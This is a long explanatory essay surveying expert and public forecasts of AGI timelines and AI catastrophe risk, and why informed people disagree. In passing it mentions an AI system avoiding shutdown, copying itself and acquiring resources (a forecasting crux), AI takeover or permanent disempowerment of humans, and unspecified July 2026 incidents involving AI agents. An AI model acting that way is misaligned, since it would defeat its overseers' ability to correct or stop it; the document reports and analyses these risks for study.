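Nobody can measure directly whether AGI exists, so LEAP settles some questions by polling its own members. In an early wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and critics pointed out that the expected share of a panel choosing an outcome is different from the probability of that outcome.

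A forecast of vote share equals a probability only under special assumptions, such as everyone voting the same way. One panel member might be certain that 23% of the panel will pick rapid progress and 77% will pick something else, while another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will pick it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first thinks rapid progress has no chance of winning the vote. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then corrected both its report and its announcement.

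The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids this mistake because the institute asked for the probability of a majority vote. It is still a forecast of what people will agree on, so a panel member who expects AGI in 2040 could give a later year because most of the panel might take a while to recognise it.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was about risk. Experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which at today's population is more than 820 million people.

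| Median expert forecast of an AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The outer columns come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the middle one from a September post on forecasting by AI models.

Asking experts to assume a scenario separates their views on how soon AI will advance from their views on how bad the outcome would be. The rapid column is close to the second factor in the formula for P(doom), the probability of catastrophe given superintelligence. Someone with the doom view would put it above 50%, at least if they expect people to die rather than just lose control. The median expert puts it at 10%. Most of the panel's experts would therefore reject the doom view even if they were certain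 that AI would advance quickly, so doubt about rapid progress is not the only reason for the panel's low overall figure.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. The experts thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

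LEAP's definition of catastrophe excludes many outcomes that people worry about. It would not count AI taking permanent control of the world if everyone stayed alive, or a government using AI to end democracy. The institute asked separately about authoritarianism in the world's ten largest economies, two of which currently count as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two more will become authoritarian by 2040.

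In September the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to four leading AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median forecast as 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These figures are higher than the experts' at every date, although the models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models answered three months later than the experts and had more recent news. They have become good at forecasting events that resolve soon, but nobody can yet check whether that skill carries over to events decades away.

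### Benefits in the same scenarios

Wave 10 covered the possible benefits, between June 16 and July 7. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports these median expert forecasts:

| | Recent level | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
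| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The median LEAP expert, asked to assume that AI surpasses the best humans by 2030, expects American life expectancy to be 95 in 2100. Ten extra years of life is an enormous benefit, but 95 is far short of the 150-year lifespan that Amodei thinks possible within a decade of powerful AI.

Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. Experts expect 5% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, which is in the same range as the Chicago Fed survey's forecasts. They expect emerging and developing economies to grow by about 6% with rapid progress, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some panel members worried that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10% in advanced economies in 2050.

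The panel also does not expect people to become much more satisfied with their lives. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and no group's median forecast rose above 6.1 in any scenario.

Together, Waves 9 and 10 show that the typical expert doubts both extremes even when assuming rapid progress. In explaining their forecasts, many forecasters wrote that poverty and weak health systems, more than a lack of treatments, would keep people dying of infectious diseases. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same argument. The scenario may also be hard to imagine fully, so someone who accepts it in principle could still forecast life expectancy mostly by extending the past trend.

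All three waves ended before METR's report on Anthropic, which might have raised the panel's odds of rapid progress.

### Where experts and the public differ

Experts on the panel are more optimistic than the public about AI overall, and also more likely to expect a major accident or attack.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
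| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Median probability that AI causes a major harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The first three rows give the share of each group who agree, and the last gives a probability. These answers do not fit on a single scale from pessimism to optimism. The simplest explanation is that experts and superforecasters expect AI to matter more than the public does, and a more important technology can do more good and more harm. The public's lower ratings of AI's technological importance fit this explanation. Relationships are an exception, because experts and the public are about equally pessimistic about them.

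The public may still worry about AI despite its lower estimate of harm. Someone can think a disaster that kills 50 people is unlikely and still expect AI to make life worse by taking their job or making their children lonelier.

### AI safety leaders

A survey of people who work on the most extreme risks gives very different numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security polled the people due to attend, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and the wider study of existential risk. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers.

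One survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The median respondent gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. About one in five respondents gave it at least a 50% chance by 2030.

The definition is stricter than LEAP's because it includes physical work. Several people said that robotics made their dates later, and one of them would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. But the definition is also looser, because it allows up to a tenth of jobs to remain beyond AI. These differences partly cancel out, so most of the 17-year gap between this group's median and that of LEAP's experts is probably real disagreement.

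The organisers also asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, although AI was clearly the main concern. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the probability of extinction alone below 10%. Another would not count a future without humans as they exist today if human preferences still had a major influence.

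Most of this group therefore fits the either-way view better than the doom view, even though its members work on the danger professionally. Nine of the 59 gave 70% or more. When the organisers asked which problems deserved more resources, 43 people wanted more for preventing humans from using AI to seize power. Respondents on average slightly favoured devoting fewer resources to stopping takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those with longer timelines.

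Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.25, which means that a linear relationship with timelines accounts for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Its timelines are now outdated as forecasts, but the survey is still one of the best demonstrations of how much a question's wording can change the answer.

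"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey in which 1,714 researchers were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave that a 50% chance by 2116.

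These answers are inconsistent. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. The job milestone should therefore come no later than the task milestone, but the forecasts put it 69 years later. A similar gap appeared in 2016 and 2022, so it was not a fluke of one sample.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, researchers had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may have made it harder for them to imagine that every job could soon be automated.

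The form of the question changed forecasts considerably, even for the same milestone. Some researchers gave the year in which they thought the probability of machines being able to do every task would reach 50%, and their forecast was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. That difference is as large as the gap between LEAP's experts and the AI safety leaders. The safety leaders gave years for fixed probabilities, which tends to produce earlier dates, so the question format could explain some of the difference between their forecasts and those of other groups.

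The researchers gave a median probability of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of machines being able to do every task, and 60% that it would be within 30 years. Alexander expects a much faster transition, with a median of four years for a similar step. Yet when Grace and colleagues described the argument for an intelligence explosion within five years, the median researcher gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. Some researchers may have found the argument plausible in general but hesitated to put a short deadline on its conclusion.

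Of the researchers surveyed, 68% thought good results more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists also saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad results, such as human extinction. Among the researchers who expected bad results, 59% saw at least a 5% chance of extremely good ones. Something like the view that AI could turn out very well or very badly was therefore common among AI researchers before company leaders made it famous. The researchers were divided on which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 35% choosing a slower pace than the current one and 39% a faster one.

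### Comparing the figures

The table below compares the main results. It also includes a 2022 tournament, which Grace and colleagues describe, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters and AI experts about extinction.

| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, for non-physical work, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
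| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI that could automate over 90% of jobs | 2033 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in all occupations | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |
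| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI, at any time | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 3% |

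All the percentages are medians. The median is the middle answer when everyone's answers are in order, so a few very high answers barely affect it, though they can raise the mean a great deal. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the same median and mean for the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment from AI, which had no time limit.

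The two surveys also measure different outcomes. LEAP's measure includes a catastrophe that kills a billion people, which would not count as extinction in the 2023 survey, and leaves out AI that rules over people without killing them, which could count there as disempowerment. The matching 5% figures from LEAP's experts and the 2023 researchers are therefore partly a coincidence.

The 10% answer about control has the same logical problem as the dates for tasks and occupations. Extinction because people cannot control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the researchers who answered the narrower question gave a higher median. A specific story can seem more probable than a general statement that includes it, because the story is easier to picture.

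Very small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. In another experiment by Karger and colleagues, participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction fell by a factor of almost a million. Grace, in *FAQ*, doubts that this undermines the 5% median, because nobody seems to have repeated the result and a person who means 0.0001% would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. Her reply is persuasive for the typical researcher, but less so for those who gave the lowest answers.

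When Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe the risks of AI in their own words, few named existential risk. Grace points out that only 4% of the people contacted for this survey responded, compared with 15% for her 2023 survey. But the two surveys could get different results even with perfect samples, because an open question measures what comes to mind first. A researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely may well mention misinformation or unemployment instead.

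The 2023 survey contains some evidence for this explanation. Of the 1,345 researchers who rated a list of eleven worrying scenarios, only 115 added one of their own. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still had a median estimate of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the other respondents.

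## Why informed people disagree

People who have studied AI for years can look at the same systems and give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of hundreds. They may start from different assumptions, know different things, work among different colleagues or have different interests to protect. Some evidence supports each explanation, but none accounts for the whole gap.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests and looked for the root disagreements, leaving out any that would disappear once another was resolved.

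| Type of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining disagreements concern definitions. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Karger and colleagues found something similar among economists and other experts, who disagreed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy.

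The language models had to infer many premises that guests left unstated, and may have got some wrong. Some pairs also come from interviews recorded years apart, so part of the disagreement about forecasts may just reflect when people spoke. Even so, if informed people mostly agree about what AI can do today, better measurements of today's AI will not be enough to resolve their disagreements.

### Different starting assumptions

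One way to forecast an unusual event is to ask how often similar events have happened, but people can choose different comparisons. Someone who starts from humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years, and from how slowly new technologies have usually spread, will find extinction this century very unlikely. Someone who starts from the current pace of AI progress, or from the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents, may find it more likely. Both may agree that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, yet disagree about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will survive alongside something much smarter than they are.

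The choice of starting point also affects which outcome seems to need a long chain of events, which can lead to very different risk estimates even when no single step's probability looks extreme. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of extinction is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Suppose instead that survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance. The probability of survival is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of disaster.

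The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could close the gap between people who disagree about AI risk. It ran an eight-week "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

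The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 people whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and held one-to-one meetings every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

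| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

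Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause either. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other would have put them, although this is a fairly shallow test of understanding. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

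The worried group and the sceptics differed much more about what would happen next. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks, along with robotics and deployment, to take a very long time. The two groups were closer on a wider set of bad outcomes, including the death of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

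| Median probability of a very bad outcome from AI | Worried participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Over the full thousand years, the groups are only ten points apart, so much of their disagreement is about speed, even though the headline question was about the outcome. But they also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill people.

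### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic thought this 1% likely, and the median worried participant 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and worried participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

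For one pair, a sceptic with the pseudonym Flint and a worried participant called Riley, the expected figure was higher, at about 23%. Flint put the risk of catastrophe at 1.1% and would raise it to 1.3% if METR found these abilities. Riley put it at 30% and would raise it to 35% if METR found them, or lower it to about 24% if it did not. The gap between the two would therefore widen if METR found the abilities and otherwise narrow, mainly because Riley's estimate would fall.

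This can happen even when both people reason well. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability if false)

Suppose two people see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is if AI isn't. Someone who started with a 0.1% estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises to 1%, and someone who started at 25% rises to 77%. Both gave the evidence the same weight, but the gap between them grew from 25 points to 76. To reach 25%, the first person would have needed evidence that was about 333 times as likely, rather than ten times.

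The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face comes much closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, but if Flint's answers are typical, even a clearer case would not have turned many sceptics into pessimists. Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. Across both groups, ten people thought economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would indicate greater danger, eight thought it would indicate less, and four thought it would make no difference.

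In theory, a well-informed person's disagreement should itself be evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same probabilities and know each other's current ones cannot go on disagreeing. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cautions that assuming identical starting points is a problem in practice. People must also trust each other's reasoning. Superforecasters becoming worried about AI was the most informative event on the sceptics' list. Alignment researchers changing their minds ranked second for the worried group, but the median sceptic thought this would tell them nothing.

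Rosenberg and colleagues think these differences go beyond AI, because the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* questioned this. One suggested that the longer arguments may come from the position rather than the people, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. That worry is reasonable, but superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within two years, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to forecasts about 2100.

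The project's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they don't represent everyone with an opinion on AI. Staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, also recommended some of the worried participants. But people are stubborn about other subjects too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

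### Different knowledge and mental models

Many sceptics may also be unfamiliar with the main arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. They reported how well they knew certain ideas and rated their agreement with nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

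The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and tended to want AGI later, if at all.

| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
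|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages come from about ten people at most. The clusters are tendencies rather than camps, and even groups that disagree on every earlier row substantially agree on the last one.

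Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is a central idea in arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, were less likely to agree that we can always turn AI off (15%, compared with 41% of other respondents).

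Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That may be true, but familiarity could equally result from concern. Someone who already fears that AI will escape control has a reason to read about it, and anyone who takes a job in AI safety will learn the terms. A third factor, such as expecting AGI soon, could cause both. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

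The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could reverse the explanation and argue that they might worry because they think about imaginary future systems instead of the ones engineers build. The survey cannot show which group's ignorance matters more.

Experiments are a better test, since they change what people know and then measure their opinions. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between readings were not significant. But a reading of under five minutes is a weak test of whether information can change views that professionals have held for years.

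A talk by Nate Soares at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk afterwards and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Before the talk, attendees who knew more about the arguments were no more worried than those who knew less. Soares is an advocate, and people who choose to attend a talk on his book may be unusually open to his argument, so this shows only that hearing it can make newcomers more worried, at least immediately afterwards.

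Unfamiliarity with the arguments is a poor explanation for the views of the most committed sceptics. The superforecasters in the 2023 collaboration read the arguments, questioned specialists and still put the risk near 0.1%. In the large survey of AI researchers that year, those who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. Teaching more engineers about instrumental convergence might change some minds, but it probably wouldn't resolve most of the dispute.

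### Different workplaces

People also learn from their colleagues. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

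They disagreed more about how hard it would be. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path through steady improvements to existing methods. Academics more often expected fundamental obstacles, such as AI's inability to tell a groundbreaking idea from an ordinary one. In Field's earlier survey, industry respondents were about as doubtful as academics that existing methods could produce AGI, so the important divide may be between the leading companies and everyone else.

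Direct experience is one reason for the disagreement. A former company researcher said that insiders had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Staff may also see models before the public does, and 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable systems for internal or government use. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled suggests that company staff had noticed a real change.

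Companies and universities also reward different opinions. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss recursive self-improvement. A PhD student said anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. This culture could make academics too slow to accept an old prediction if it starts to come true. But AI has a long history of failed promises, and the more sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate.

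The figure of 20 out of 25 does not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who agree to spend an hour discussing an intelligence explosion probably take the idea more seriously than those who decline.

### Who joins which group

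Views differ between workplaces partly because people choose jobs that fit what they already believe. Interviewees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the leading companies. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has less reason to join a company trying to build it, and someone who considers the risk negligible is unlikely to make a career of preventing it.

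Self-selection can make a view dominate a small group even when few people in the wider field hold it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers are very worried about extinction. If 20% of the worried researchers go into safety research but only 1% of the others do, the safety field will have 20 worried members and nine others. More than two-thirds of safety researchers would then be very worried, compared with a tenth of all researchers. A department whose members think talk of superintelligence is foolish can become just as one-sided by hiring people who agree.

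Many people join groups whose views they already share, so a group's consensus is weaker evidence than its size suggests. This does not show that the group is wrong, since some members may have joined because they examined the arguments early and carefully.

### The charge that fear is marketing

In September and October 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and company leaders called for a slowdown, critics across the political spectrum accused the industry of using fear to market AI. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), published in Fortune, argued that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the technology is. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argued that such warnings win press coverage and impress investors. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) called the tactic "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated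 self-criticism that promotes a technology.

A related charge is that the warnings distract people from harm that is already happening. Richard Seymour made this argument from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The columnist David Marcus made it from the right in *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems* (2026), which listed social media addiction and biased algorithms among the neglected problems.

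The critics are right that companies can gain from sounding dangerous. Warnings can attract investment and encourage rules that burden small rivals, and they may help with hiring if researchers prefer a company that seems responsible. Seymour observes that the warnings have not hurt business. But promises of abundance help companies raise money more directly than forecasts of extinction do, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to play down the danger. Someone who discounts warnings because of the speaker's interests therefore has the same reason to discount promises of abundance and reassurances about risk.

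The warnings do not come mainly from people who profit from them, so marketing alone does not explain them. Coxon gave up his job. Gary Marcus, who rejects Coxon's forecast, defended him against false claims about his career and valued his account of what people inside the companies think. A resignation is good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken. Jones complains that Coxon offered no evidence and little detail about how extinction would happen.

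People who don't sell AI have also expressed concern. In Field's survey, where most respondents were academics, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration often considered their own low estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Nearly everyone has some stake in the debate, so looking for a disinterested side will not settle it. Safety organisations need donations, authors want readers, and a person who warns of the end of the world may enjoy feeling important. Their critics also have audiences and reputations, and a prominent sceptic would find it embarrassing to admit a mistake.

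A person's motive for making a claim weakens their word as evidence without making the claim itself less likely to be true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. An executive would call it dangerous 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe, because the warning attracts attention. By Bayes' rule, the executive's warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 14%. If the warning came instead from an independent tester who would give it 90% of the time when it was true and 9% when it was false, the estimate should rise to about 53%.

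If the executive would say the same thing whether or not it were true, the listener should stay at 10%, rather than drop to 1% because the executive is selling something. An insurance company profits from fear of floods, but that doesn't make a flood any less likely. Someone who distrusts every AI company can reasonably ignore what its leaders say about extinction, but would still have to explain what OpenAI's agents did in July.

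## How views have shifted over time

Expert forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive moved earlier from about 2020, later in the second half of 2025, and much earlier again in 2026. Views on whether it would turn out well have followed a different course, and many people changed their view on one question but not the other.

### Early surveys and the warnings of 2023

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the first large surveys on the subject in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups, including the hundred most-cited AI researchers, when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer from the 170 people who replied was a 50% chance by 2040. Respondents also gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years, and on average put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Two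 of the four groups came from conferences on the theory of AI and on AGI, so their members probably took the idea more seriously than most researchers did.

For the next ten years, mostly specialists discussed the question. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and GPT-4, released the following March, brought it to a wider public. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers before and after these releases. In little more than a year, the combined forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both surveys.

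Two public statements came out between those surveys. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The statement called for no specific action, which helps explain why people who disagreed about much else could all sign it.

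### Acceleration and the call for a ban

In 2024 and 2025 governments and companies talked more about winning the race to build AI and less about its dangers. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, and a few weeks later Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In May 2023 Altman had asked US senators to support licensing for the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

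Predicted dates for AGI moved closer over the same period, partly because of new models that reason at length before they answer. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Official concern faded even though AGI seemed to be getting nearer. A change of government in Washington and fear of Chinese competition explain this better than any evidence that alignment had become easier.

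On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed this one too, as did Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The company leaders who had signed in 2023 did not. Agreeing that extinction would be bad had not required them to change their work, but a ban would have stopped their main project.

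The call came at an awkward time, because many people who followed AI closely were pushing back their forecasts. GPT-5 had disappointed users in August, and in October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that useful AI agents were about a decade away.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027* with three others, have documented their changes of mind unusually well. Most of the figures below up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the later ones come from its quarterly updates.

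| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070: AI equal to human intelligence | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050: human-level AI | |
| November 2020 | 2030: the "point of no return" | |
| 2021 | 2029: AGI | 2060: transformative AI |
| July 2022 | | 2050: transformative AI |
| December 2022 | 2027: AGI | |
| November 2023 | 2027: AI that can do 99% of fully remote jobs | |
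| January 2024 | 2027: AGI | 2038: AGI |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035: AGI |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027: AGI | 2032: AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028: the intelligence explosion | 2031: AGI |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029: AGI | 2033: AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030: AGI | 2035: AGI |
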